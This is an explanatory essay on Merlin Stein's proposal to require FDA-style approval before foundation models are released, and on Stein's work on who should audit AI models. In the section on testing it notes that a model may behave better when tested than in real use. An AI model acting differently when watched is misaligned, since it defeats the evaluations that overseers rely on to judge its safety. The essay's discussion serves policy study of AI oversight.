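# Merlin Stein on FDA-style pre-market approval for AI

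## Merlin Stein and how the FDA approves medical devices

Merlin Stein is a researcher at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Stein studies what AI regulators can learn from industries where governments already police severe risks, such as medicine, aviation and nuclear power. Stein's best-known proposal, made with a co-author, is about foundation models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies use to build products. Under the proposal, developers would have to convince a regulator that a foundation model is safe before releasing it, much as makers of the riskiest medical devices must convince the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Such a rule is usually called pre-market approval.

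Stein was a doctoral candidate at Oxford when the proposal came out in December 2023, and Stein's 2024 papers give an address at the university's Blavatnik School of Government. Stein later contributed to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which Stein wrote alone, lists affiliations with both Oxford and the institute and catalogues 177,436 tools that AI systems use to read data or act on other software.

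Stein made the main argument in three earlier texts, all co-written. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) contains the proposal for foundation models. Stein wrote it with Connor Dunlop, who then led the British research institute's EU policy work. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi, Theresa Kriecherbauer, Amin Oueslati and Robert Trager asked who should run the tests. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024), Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop examined what governments should monitor once a model is in use. Stein and Dunlop had already raised that subject in a June 2024 blog post, *Safe beyond sale*. Trager is also the visible link to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that lists Trager as its International Governance Lead.

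The proposal rests on a particular picture of how the FDA works, and parts of that picture are tidier than the agency's practice.

### The agency and the disasters behind it

The FDA enforces American law on food, medicines and medical devices. It employed around 18,000 people in 2022 and had a budget of about $8 billion in 2023, roughly half of it from mandatory fees on the companies it oversees. US consumers spend about 20 cents of every dollar on products it regulates.

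The FDA originally had no power to keep a drug off the market. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned interstate trade in adulterated or misbranded products, and bills to go further failed in Congress between 1930 and 1937. In 1937, Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine made with a toxic solvent that nobody had tested, killed more than 100 people. The next year, Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which shifted the burden of proof to developers by requiring them to show the FDA safety evidence for a new drug before selling it.

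The FDA used its new power to refuse approval of thalidomide, which doctors in other countries prescribed to pregnant women. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute report, the drug caused an estimated 80,000 miscarriages and infant deaths worldwide and left 20,000 children with deformities, though other counts of the affected children are nearer 10,000. Although the FDA had refused to approve the drug, Congress still strengthened the approval requirements. The Kefauver-Harris Amendment of 1962 required substantial evidence that a new drug works, as well as evidence that it is safe.

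Both laws were mainly about drugs. Congress did not require pre-market approval for high-risk devices until 1976, when it also created the device classes on which the comparison with AI depends. Stein and Dunlop leave that step out of their timeline.

### Device classes and the five steps

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I devices are low-risk, and their failure has no critical consequences. Class II devices are medium-risk. Class III devices could cause severe harm, and include those that enter the body, keep a patient alive or guide critical clinical decisions. Software can fall into any of the three classes.

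A device's class determines how much evidence the developer must provide and how many approval gates it must pass. An approval gate is a point in development that a company may pass only once the regulator finds the evidence on safety and efficacy sufficient. Neither safety nor efficacy has a fixed threshold. Safety is a judgement that the risk of harm is acceptable, and efficacy is the probability that a defined group of patients will benefit from using the device for a given medical problem.

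Stein and Dunlop illustrate the process at its strictest with a hypothetical product, software that guides a robotic arm to draw blood. A neural network, trained on labelled images, finds a suitable vein and directs the arm to it. Stein and Dunlop follow the product through five steps, combining the procedures for drugs and devices where that simplifies the explanation.

In the first stage, discovery and development, the developer works out which class the product belongs to, runs its own tests, and records its data and algorithms in a quality management system. This system is a set of procedures and records that the FDA can inspect later. The FDA also advises the developer on the next steps. Stein and Dunlop place the blood-drawing software in Class III because it may count as an in-vitro diagnostic. This classification is loose, since the FDA assigns in-vitro diagnostics to all three classes,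 but the example needs a Class III product to show the full procedure.

Pre-clinical research follows, which for a new drug means animal testing. The developer proposes endpoints and the FDA approves them. An endpoint is an outcome that both agree, before a trial, to use as a measure of safety or benefit. For a heart stent, it might be the percentage reduction in major cardiac events. Agreeing beforehand stops a company from picking whichever result looks best after the trial. The blood-drawing software would normally skip animal testing because it automates a procedure that nurses already perform.

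The third step is research on people. The developer submits a protocol to an ethics board and to the FDA and, once they approve it, hires an independent contractor to run the study. Drugs go through three phases, from fewer than 100 participants to as many as 3,000, and the last phase can take four years. The software company asks for a lighter study, which would observe the device in use instead of randomly assigning patients to the robot or to a nurse. The FDA agrees, and the trial runs at 15 sites with 50 patients each. The targets are 98 per cent accuracy and shorter waiting times at clinics. Nobody reports a significant adverse event.

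Such a trial would give decent evidence on accuracy but much weaker evidence on rare injuries. With 750 patients, 98 per cent accuracy means 15 failures, and sampling error alone leaves the true figure between roughly 97 and 99 per cent. Even if none of the 750 patients were seriously injured, the usual 95 per cent confidence would only rule out serious injury rates above about one in 250. If clinics then used the software on a million people, a rate just under that limit would seriously injure close to 4,000 of them.

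In the fourth step, FDA staff review the file. They can ask for more data, inspect the company's records and visit its sites. For a product as novel as this one, they might also consult an advisory committee, which can include patients, academics, consumer groups and industry. Stein and Dunlop write that the FDA may delegate the decision to such a committee, although formally these committees only advise. The review ends in approval or a request for more evidence.

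The fifth step is monitoring after sale, and the numbers in the trial show why the FDA needs it. Every device carries a unique identifier so that investigators can trace an injury to a particular product. The agency also keeps a database of adverse events and can issue a recall. In the example, a safety incident leads the FDA to inspect the company's facilities and internal emails. Every six months it also reviews a one per cent sample of patient data and interviews patients and staff at a randomly chosen site. The sample is good for spotting a general decline in accuracy but poor at finding rare harms, which the FDA has to detect mostly through incident reports. If 20 patients had suffered the same injury, the chance that a one per cent sample would include any of them is less than one in five.

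A developer can agree on a change control plan with the FDA in advance and then update the product within that plan without seeking approval again. A new use still needs a new approval. This provision matters a great deal for software, which, unlike a pill, changes after sale.

### Five features that the report credits with reducing risk

Stein and Dunlop attribute the FDA's record to five features working together. Their evidence is a literature review and interviews with 20 people, six of them specialists in medical software regulation, including former FDA leaders. They acknowledge that the sample is small and that many interviewees may strongly favour an FDA model. They did not measure how much risk each feature removes, so the list is informed opinion about why the system works.

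The FDA scrutinizes riskier and more novel products more closely. When deciding where to place approval gates, it weighs how severe and how likely a harm is, how long people are exposed to it, how detectable it is and how uncertain these estimates are. It also considers the company's compliance history. This reserves the most expensive reviews for the products the FDA has the most to learn about.

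The FDA is in continuous contact with the developer. Its employees see the trial design before the trial starts and the data when it ends, and they can inspect at any stage. They assess the riskiest products themselves rather than rely on private auditors, who may have a profit motive. For Class II devices, the agency accepts help from accredited outside reviewers.

The FDA can also legally demand a wide range of information, including trial results, patient data and, in some cases, internal emails. It makes very little of this public, releasing only a summary of the safety and efficacy evidence after approval.

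Because companies bear the burden of proof, they pay for the trials, and their product stays off the market if the evidence is missing or unconvincing. Withholding information therefore hurts the company rather than the regulator. A former FDA chief counsel told Stein and Dunlop that, as a result, "there is interest in educating the FDA about the technology". The burden of proof looks like the strongest item on the list, because it gives companies their own reason to share information that the agency would otherwise have to compel them to provide.

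An approval gate works only if it covers the right parts of a product and comes at the right time. For medical software, it covers every component, including code from other suppliers. A developer that uses open-source code of unknown origin must either test it or isolate it from anything critical. Stein and Dunlop distinguish risk origination, the point where a risk first arises, from risk proliferation, the point where it spreads beyond control. A useful gate falls between the two, late enough for someone to identify the risk and early enough to contain it. Some risks become clear only once the intended use is known, for example whether a device will go to hospitals or to care homes. The FDA often starts with a broad evidence requirement, such as showing that a product does not harm the body, and makes it more specific as exploratory results come in.

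The last feature is a balance between safety and innovation. Software that controls a patient's oxygen might perform slightly worse than a trained professional and still do good overall if it frees up staff and reaches more patients. The FDA can approve a product with severe risks if the benefits are high enough, and it can limit a technology such as gene editing to narrow experiments while the uncertainty is large. Stein and Dunlop think Congress and the public kept granting the agency powers because it struck this balance, mostly delivering access to mostly safe products.

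They conclude that the five features together ensure safety "in most cases". The article they cite there is about how FDA failures contributed to the opioid crisis, which is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the phrase.

### Most medical software takes a shorter route

Hardly any medical software goes through the process that the blood-drawing example illustrates, which is a bigger problem with using the example as a guide to the FDA. Stein and Dunlop say in a footnote that only about 2 per cent of medical software is in Class III. They also note that the FDA accepts more uncertainty about risks when it lets software onto the market than it would for a drug, and relies on monitoring to catch what it missed.

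Much of the remaining software reaches the market through a procedure called 510(k). The FDA clears a product if the developer shows that it is similar enough to one already on the market, called the predicate device. The developer does not have to prove from scratch that the product is safe and effective. The procedure makes sense for small changes to well-understood products, and it spares companies trials that can cost tens of millions of dollars.

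The weakness is that a newly cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next. Each comparison may be reasonable on its own, even if the tenth device in the chain does something that nobody examined when the FDA reviewed the original. Reviews of the procedure have found this drift and call it "predicate creep". Stein and Dunlop list it as a limitation of the FDA model, under the heading of false similarity.

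The proposal would apply the FDA's treatment of Class III devices to foundation models. That treatment is the exception in medical software, and the FDA can be that strict with a few products partly because it clears so many others based on their similarity to earlier products. Developers of foundation models also release new versions of earlier products, often several in a year. A regulator that copied the whole FDA system, not just its top tier, would have to decide when a new version is close enough to the old one to skip the full review.

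## The case for requiring approval before a foundation model is released

An "FDA for AI" was already a popular idea when Stein and Dunlop proposed requiring approval before a foundation model is released. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had told the US Senate in May 2023 that an FDA-like safety review should be the first priority. The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio had asked for something similar, and 43 submissions to a US government consultation on AI accountability mentioned the FDA. Few of these people had explained what a regulator would examine or when, and Stein and Dunlop tried to do so.

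Stein and Dunlop drew on the same literature review and 20 interviews they used for their account of the FDA. Besides the specialists in medical software, they interviewed nine people from civil society, three from leading AI companies and two who evaluate or audit AI systems. One interviewee was Robert Trager, who later became Stein's co-author. The sample was small and perhaps sympathetic to the FDA. Stein and Dunlop asked what it would take to apply the agency's approach to AI, not whether that approach is the best one, and left the comparison with other regulators, such as those for aviation and road safety, to later research.

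### The argument and its weak joint

Stein and Dunlop start by comparing foundation models to the FDA's Class III devices. They argue that the models are at least as complex, more novel, and potentially as dangerous. A faulty blood-drawing robot harms patients one at a time, but a single flaw in a foundation model can turn up in thousands of places at once because millions of people use the same model and other companies build products on it.

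The word "potentially" is important here. Stein and Dunlop concede that nobody fully understands the risks and that risk modelling is "poor or non-existent", so in 2023 the severity was largely a forecast. That forecast is easier to defend now. Anthropic's Mythos model, launched in April 2026, caused concern in both Washington and Brussels, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

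Approval works when a regulator can identify a risk before it spreads. Medicines usually meet this condition because the harm begins with distribution, which the FDA controls. Even software with many medical uses can meet it if people broadly agree on how the software could hurt someone.

Foundation models fit the condition badly because it is hard to pin down where their risks originate and where they proliferate. Stein and Dunlop give the example of people using OpenAI's GPT-4 to write code for phishing, which tricks victims into handing over personal information. The risk may have originated in training, when the model acquired a general ability to write code, or after release, when OpenAI let the model answer requests that suited phishers. The ability could spread through a leak of the model, a public chatbot such as ChatGPT, the interface through which other companies' software calls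 the model, or the products those companies sell. Bias has even more possible origins, including the training data, the way developers cleaned it, and users' prompts.

Stein and Dunlop nevertheless recommend an approval gate just before wide release, because this is "the most obvious point at which risks can proliferate". But they started from the condition that approval works only where a regulator can find risks before they spread. If nobody can reliably do that for foundation models, the gate might stop the wrong models or none at all.

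A regulator can test for an ability without knowing where it came from. Before GPT-4 was released, for example, an examiner could have asked it for phishing code and seen whether it complied. The origin matters more for deciding who should fix the problem. Risks that nobody thinks to test for are harder to handle, and for those Stein and Dunlop rely partly on monitoring after release.

Their main answer is an approval process that changes as the regulator learns. At first, developers would face light approval requirements and strong disclosure requirements. They would submit exploratory evidence, which the regulator would use to decide what to ask for next. Once regulators had agreed on benchmarks, they would set fixed thresholds and endpoints. They could then revise the requirements through binding guidance, without new legislation.

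This seems a sensible way to build a regulator, but approval would be a weak safeguard in the early years. Stein and Dunlop want developers to prove safety from the beginning, although nobody has yet settled what would count as proof. The regulator could therefore reject almost any model for lack of evidence, or approve almost any that was submitted with enough documents. The first version would in effect be a disclosure rule with a discretionary veto, though the veto would still give companies a reason to explain their products properly.

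### What a developer would have to submit

An application would include the developer's records on training data and computing power, an outside audit, and the results of internal tests, including red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its failures. Stein and Dunlop would make the audit compulsory. The developer could also run a sandbox, a small trial deployment that the regulator watches. They treat this as optional, although it is the closest thing in the proposal to a clinical trial. Sandbox participants could be a representative sample of the public, expert attackers or the likely users of a particular application. In uncertain cases the regulator would consult a committee with public members, much as the FDA consults patients, before making the decision itself.

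Until enough auditors and sandboxes exist, developers could restrict access to their models. For instance, they might release a model to vetted researchers first and learn from that before the public starts using it.

This first gate would cover risks that a model poses across many settings, while a second would cover risks that depend on the setting. A company that wanted to use an approved model in a critical energy system would still need the energy regulator's consent, but the review would be much shorter than for an unapproved model. For a system that allocates doctors' time based on patients' symptoms, the evidence at the second gate might be an observational study, as for some medical devices.

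The biggest gap in the proposal is that it doesn't settle whether every foundation model would need approval or only an upper tier, a question Stein and Dunlop call beyond the scope of their paper. They do suggest some measures for deciding. Some describe the model itself, such as how general it is, whether it handles images or sound as well as text, and how the developer distributes it. Others describe its reach, such as the number of users, queries and products built on it. But nobody can measure reach before a model is released. Those figures could bring a model under closer review once it became popular, but by then it would already have been released.

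New versions raise a similar difficulty. Stein and Dunlop want developers to share planned changes in advance, and want a substantial change outside the plan to trigger extra checks, such as an audit or more red teaming. They do not define "substantial", and developers would have good reason to argue over which changes count. They also leave open the steps of a review, how a regulator would enforce the rule and whether governments need a new agency for it.

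The approval requirement is one of 16 recommendations, several of which are meant to make it workable. At the data and computing stage, developers would notify the regulator of large training runs and document their data. A registry of advanced chips would help the regulator spot unreported training runs. These early checks matter because someone could steal or leak a model before its developer applied to release it. At the application stage, existing regulators would approve high-risk uses, and companies would tell customers which foundation model they were using. After release, developers would report incidents, and the regulator could investigate them and force a harmful model out of use. Fees on larger developers would provide some of the funding. Stein and Dunlop want the regulator's budget to be at least comparable to those of nuclear or aviation regulators. Britain's Civil Aviation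 Authority, one of the regulators they use for comparison, has a revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff.

### Cost and delay

Drug trials are so expensive that mostly large companies run them, and Stein and Dunlop accept that requiring approval for AI could likewise favour incumbents. They reply that regulators can help small companies through the process. The European Medicines Agency, the EU's counterpart to the FDA for medicines, has an office that offers small and medium-sized firms advice and reduced fees. The approval rate for these firms rose from 40 per cent in 2016 to 89 per cent in 2020, and Stein and Dunlop attribute part of the rise to the office.

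The figures are encouraging, but the objection still stands because they measure the success rate only among firms that applied. That rate would also rise if weaker firms stopped applying, and it excludes any firm that gave up earlier because it could not afford the trials. Advice and lower fees do little to reduce the cost of the trials, which is usually the largest part of the total.

Stein and Dunlop also suggest lighter requirements for small companies with few users. That would help start-ups, but having few customers doesn't reliably mean a company's models are low-risk. A small company that publishes a capable model for anyone to download can spread a risk as widely as a large company can.

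Other critics worry more about delay. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering releasing advanced models only after they had been "proven safe", like drugs. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay written in reply, attributes the FDA's caution to its incentives, because the public blames officials for approving a harmful drug but hardly ever for the deaths of people waiting for a good one. Its main example is propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA first approved three years after it became available in Europe. According to estimates the essay cites, delays to propranolol and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year.

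The essay contrasts the 10 to 15 years a drug typically takes to reach the market with the 10 to 15 months an AI model often stays current. The comparison is unfair, because the figure for drugs runs from discovery to registration and includes years of laboratory work and trials, much of which companies would do even without an approval requirement. But even a six-month review would take up 40 to 60 per cent of such a model's useful life. Stein and Dunlop set no time limit for a review. They suggest a faster route for AI with clear benefits, such as tools for scientific discovery, but this is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because a model that helps chemists may also help people who write phishing emails.

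### Whether AI meets the conditions for approval

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) raise a more basic objection in *An FDA for AI?*. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, has written a history of the FDA's power over medicines. He and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing plus a veto based on the results, and they ask what makes this combination work for drugs.

The FDA knows what it is regulating, usually a molecule, and which company is responsible for it. It can see that trials are taking place. Selling a drug in secret is hard because doctors and insurers also have to deal with it. Above all, regulators have a good idea of what could go wrong. For example, researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and can use large trials to estimate how likely it is.

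AI meets some of these conditions. The leading developers are well known, and training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre owners could notice it. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation may even depend on an industry having few firms. That complicates the cost objection, because the concentration critics fear would also make the industry easier to supervise. But the industry might not stay concentrated if better algorithms let smaller organisations build capable models.

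A foundation model is harder to define as a product than a drug, whose molecule stays the same after sale. Customers can retrain a model on their own data or connect it to new tools, and at some point the result is arguably a new model. Foreign developers are another problem, since a model released in a country that doesn't require approval can still cause harm in one that does.

The FDA model fits AI least well in testing. Red teams tend to look for failures that people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming with the stress tests that financial supervisors ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than it does in use. Requiring tests also does not guarantee that companies will carry them out. Within five years, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up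 studies on drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Because those studies were due after approval, the figure also suggests that compliance depends heavily on the regulator's power to refuse approval.

Carpenter and Ezell see enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk as the main obstacles, but they do not conclude that approval is impossible for AI. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and European regulators, once more lenient than the FDA, moved towards its standards instead of undercutting them. This is close to Stein and Dunlop's idea of approval requirements that become stricter with experience.

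Stein and Dunlop differ from Carpenter and Ezell mainly over when to introduce the veto. Stein and Dunlop would introduce it now and set the standards later. Carpenter and Ezell think the conditions for it may not exist yet, and that regulators could learn from lighter rules first, as they did with American drugs before 1938. They acknowledge that waiting has a drawback, because the most severe AI harms might be hard to recover from. Stein and Dunlop have the stronger argument here. The FDA gained its powers after disasters, and a regulator should not plan to learn about catastrophic risks that way. Their case for an early veto still depends on tests that can identify at least some of the dangerous models.

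### The free-speech objection

In the United States, an approval requirement would also face a constitutional challenge. Courts applying the First Amendment are especially suspicious of prior restraint, or stopping speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that because AI models generate speech, requiring approval for them resembles licensing a publisher.

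The courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects the development or release of a model. The closest case is probably Daniel Bernstein's challenge in the 1990s to a rule requiring a licence to export encryption code. In 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed with Bernstein that the rule was a prior restraint. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rule before they decided it.

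Whether an approval requirement survived a legal challenge would probably depend on what the regulator tested for. A rule about the opinions or falsehoods a model produces is much closer to censorship than a rule against releasing a service that can break into computer networks, which is mostly about what the service does. Stein and Dunlop's list of risks includes misinformation and racial stereotypes as well as cybercrime and biological threats, so an American version of their proposal might need to be narrower.

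Mandatory approval would probably also need an act of Congress. In the May 2026 podcast *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball discussed why the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to make companies submit models for vetting before release.

### Who can refuse release in late 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, with the help of a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises mandatory licensing, so on paper officials cannot refuse a release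 or require developers to prove anything first.

In practice, within weeks of the order, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a de facto system of involuntary preapproval. The more left-leaning Center for American Progress reached much the same view in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), as did Lawfare in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The administration reportedly finalised its framework in August but did not publish it.

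This arrangement gives the government a veto like the FDA's, but without a published procedure for earning approval. The government can act on its own suspicions, and the developer must then persuade officials without knowing what evidence would satisfy them. Because neither side has a public standard to meet, it is hard to say who bears the burden of proof.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is much closer to what Stein and Dunlop proposed. In September, Schiff had called for a law requiring AI companies to accept independent monitors (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), his bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The regulator could therefore refuse a release. The burden would fall mainly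 on the developer, whose model would stay unreleased until the regulator was satisfied, though the split would depend on who ran the evaluations.

Two rival proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the draft SAFE AI Act, would also let the government block dangerous models. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described an earlier Senate draft that would have done the same but would also have overridden state AI laws. A power to block models is weaker than an approval requirement if developers can release them without waiting for consent, because the government must then make the case against each model, and do it quickly. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

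The EU AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, unless the model is free and open-source. That exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", whose developers must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a figure that is known before release, unlike the number of users.

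European developers must therefore produce much of the evidence that Stein and Dunlop want, but the Act lets them release a general-purpose model without official approval. From August 2026 the European Commission can fine developers and make them restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but only after it finds a fault. When the Commission wanted to examine Mythos, it negotiated access with Anthropic and confirmed the agreement on 1 June 2026, more than a month after the model's launch. High-risk applications face stricter checks before sale, which resemble Stein and Dunlop's second gate, but the Act has no equivalent of their first. Several American states have also chosen disclosure over approval. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in state bills and abroad, on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks.

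## Whether public bodies or private auditors should test the models

A regulator that demands proof of safety needs people who can judge it, and when a technology is new, most of those people work in the industry. The FDA already has this problem. When a product is novel and no benchmarks exist, it turns to consultants and advisory committees, and some of these advisers have money at stake. Stein and Dunlop's report for the Ada Lovelace Institute gives the example of the consultancy McKinsey, which advised the FDA on opioid policy while drug companies paid it to help sell opioids.

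The report also puts the share of committee members with a conflict of interest at about 25 per cent over the previous five years. That figure is unreliable because its footnote cites a 2008 news item in the medical journal JAMA, which can't describe the five years before December 2023.

Stein and Dunlop add that the FDA "regularly" waives its rule against members with conflicts of interest taking part, but the evidence is mixed. One source they cite, a blog post by the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes a 2020 meeting on Covid vaccines at which two members with declared conflicts were due to vote. One held shares in a company that stood to gain from a vaccine candidate, and the other was president of a college that was receiving at least $500,000 for its part in a trial. However, Medical Xpress (2013) reported an analysis of the limits Congress had once set on advisers with conflicts.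 The FDA never reached those limits, so it apparently found enough experts without financial ties.

AI regulators would probably find it harder, because so much of the expertise is concentrated in a few companies. Stein and Dunlop wanted regulators to examine the critical evidence themselves, with help from outside auditors, but they did not work out who should do which tests. Stein took up that question in 2024 with four other co-authors.

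### Nine industries and four kinds of auditor

Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes. Eight are American and cover aircraft certification, radio-frequency devices, medical software, company accounts, ratings of financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, defence contractors and power grids. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms. "Audit" here means any outside examination, including exploratory tests of a model.

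There are three types of AI audit. A governance audit covers the developer's procedures and records, such as its system for managing risk. A security audit checks whether someone could steal the model or its data, over a network or by walking into the building. A model audit tests the model itself.

Each audit also has three stages that different people can carry out: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. For a benchmark, these are choosing the questions, running the model on them and deciding whether the score is acceptable. This division is probably the most useful idea in the paper, since a company could run a test on its own computers while officials decided whether the result was acceptable.

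Stein and colleagues describe four idealised kinds of auditor. Public bodies have legal powers to demand access and don't depend on the company for payment, but they hire slowly, and their staff may hope to work in the industry later. Private auditors appointed by a public body bring specialist skills and have fewer conflicts of interest, but tendering is slow. Private auditors chosen by the company can expand quickly, but they want the company to choose them again. On this problem, Stein and colleagues cite, among other work, an experiment with the auditors of polluting firms in India. Internal auditors know the product best, but they share their employer's interest in releasing it.

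### Criticality and the three-step logic

Across the nine cases, governments tended to do more of the auditing themselves where "criticality" was high. Criticality combines the possible harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risk, the cost of verifying a company's claims and the sensitivity of the information involved. Governments also tended to do more in concentrated markets, because a regulator can examine a handful of firms much more easily than thousands.

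Nuclear cybersecurity is at the public end of the range. Officials and the plant's own staff collect evidence together, but only officials judge it. A failure could be catastrophic, and an audit file would show an attacker where the plant is weak, so the government restricts who can see the file. Checking a plant's defences takes inspections and simulations, but there are few operators, so the number of audits is manageable.

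Radio-frequency devices are near the private end of the range. The UK's National Risk Register, which Stein and colleagues use to rate harm, lists no disaster related to them. Their technical standards are long, and only about 5 per cent are still in development. There are also far too many devices for a regulator to test each one. Private auditors therefore collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies check the auditors.

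Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into a procedure for AI. A government first asks how critical an audit is. A critical audit needs an auditor independent of the company, either a public body or someone that body appoints. A company may choose its own auditor only if the risks are well understood and the test is standardised. The government then considers efficiency, meaning who already has the staff, skills and access, or could acquire them soonest. A large volume of audits that need no sensitive information favours private firms. Finally, the government picks the kind of auditor whose strengths fit those answers.

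### Who should run which AI tests

What an auditor can test depends largely on their access to the model. With black-box access, an auditor sees only what goes into the model and what comes out, as a user does. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, and white-box access adds all of them. Black-box access is enough for multiple-choice benchmarks, but auditors need more to draw out hidden abilities with special tools or analyse how the model reaches an answer.

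Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical grey-box and white-box tests, such as those related to national security. The results of these tests are dangerous because a list of a model's weaknesses is also a guide to misusing it. They could also spoil future tests if they ended up in a model's training data. Private auditors would do most governance, security and black-box work under public oversight, and the government would accredit them and penalise poor audits.

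The level of access a test needs is only a rough guide to who should run it, though. The paper estimates that experts testing whether a model can help with biological or nuclear weapons might need only black-box access, yet few results would be more sensitive. It would be safer to follow the first step of the paper's logic and assign tests by criticality, whatever access they need.

Stein and colleagues also suggest that a test team could include senior people from the AI company. That brings back the reliance on industry that public testing was supposed to reduce. The arrangement seems tolerable if those people only help collect the evidence and officials alone judge it, as in the nuclear case.

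The government's role might shrink over time. In aviation, medicine and nuclear cybersecurity, regulators learned from years of access to companies' information, wrote more standardised guidelines and gradually left more of the auditing to private firms.

### How many people a public body would need

To estimate staffing, Stein and colleagues divided the number of audit staff at American regulators by the revenue of the industry they oversee. They then applied the ratio to the US generative AI industry, worth $25 billion in 2024.

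| Comparison | Audit staff | US revenue | Staff per $1 billion | Staff for a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 1,207 | $184.6 billion | 6.54 | about 163 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | $63 billion | 28.92 | about 723 |
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 36 | $0.36 billion | 66.67 | about 1,667 |

Stein and colleagues conclude that a country like the United States would need hundreds of auditors if AI remains critical and concentrated. They call the figures a first, simplistic estimate, and the inputs are shaky. The figure of 1,207 staff for the FDA's device evaluation office is their own estimate, not the FDA's. They assumed that the office had 64 per cent of the device centre's 1,887 staff because it had 64 per cent of the senior posts.

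The nuclear row contains an error, because 36 people for $0.36 billion is 100 per billion, which would mean 2,500 AI auditors. It also uses a different denominator, the estimated $0.36 billion market for cybersecurity at nuclear plants. That market is a small fraction of what the plants earn, so the ratio is large.

The number of auditors needed also changes quickly with the size of the industry. OpenAI's annualised revenue alone was about $50 billion in late November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026). At the medical-device ratio, that would require about 327 auditors. This figure applies the method of Stein and colleagues to newer revenue and is not one of their results. The two revenue figures are also not exactly comparable, because their $25 billion covers only the United States and OpenAI sells worldwide.

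The bigger problem is that a developer's revenue is a poor measure of how much testing its models need. If twice as many people pay for the same model, revenue doubles but the auditors still have only one model to examine. A small developer with hardly any sales might release a model that takes months to test.

A second estimate in the paper avoids this by starting from the work an audit requires. Eleven specialists from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits estimated the staff needed to audit one model or major update. A governance audit would need only a few people for some weeks. Four kinds of test would take much more work: expert attacks on the model, attempts to draw out hidden abilities and tendencies, studies of how people interact with it, and studies of its wider effects on society. Each could occupy 10 to 100 people for a month if criticality proved high.

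Together those four come to between 40 and 400 months of work per model. If developers released 20 such models a year, the tests alone would need roughly 67 to 667 full-time staff. The 20 is only an example, which a regulator could replace with a real count of planned releases. The specialists' tenfold range is a more serious problem, and the only way to narrow it is to do more audits and record how long they take.

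### Weaknesses in the evidence

Stein and colleagues recorded who audits each industry but acknowledge that they did not measure whether the audits work. Following earlier research on how organisations share control, they assume that a regime is effective when the auditor's strengths match the industry's conditions.

Two of their own cases make this doubtful. Accounting and securities rating both score low on their scale, and private auditors do most of the auditing in both, as the logic recommends. Yet accounting had the Enron scandal, in which financial auditors withheld information, and the credit rating agencies failed badly in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. Matching the auditors to the industry evidently didn't prevent either failure. The scores may also be too low, if they reflect how harmless these industries looked in years without a crisis.

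The scores use average salaries as a proxy for how rare an auditor's skills are, and counts of Google News results for public concern. Some of the ratings are hard to defend even if these proxies are accepted. The paper's main text describes information about radio-frequency devices as less sensitive, but the appendix rates it "high" and cites export controls on aircraft electronics, apparently copied from the aviation entry. The paper rates the potential harm of medical software by an accident involving dangerous goods. The risk register gives that accident the same impact and likelihood as the disaster used for online platforms, but the paper rates medical software "high" and platforms "low".

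The uncertainty matters most for AI. Its average score across all seven factors, on a scale from 1 to 3, ranges from 1.7 to 2.86. Six of the nine industries fall within that range, from defence contractors to nuclear plants. Averaging only the four factors that make up criticality gives an even less informative range of 1.5 to 3, which includes all nine industries, with accounting scoring lowest and nuclear cybersecurity and aviation tied for highest. One therefore can't use this logic to decide who should audit AI without first deciding how dangerous AI is. Stein and colleagues accept this, and address their advice to policymakers who share their view of the risks.

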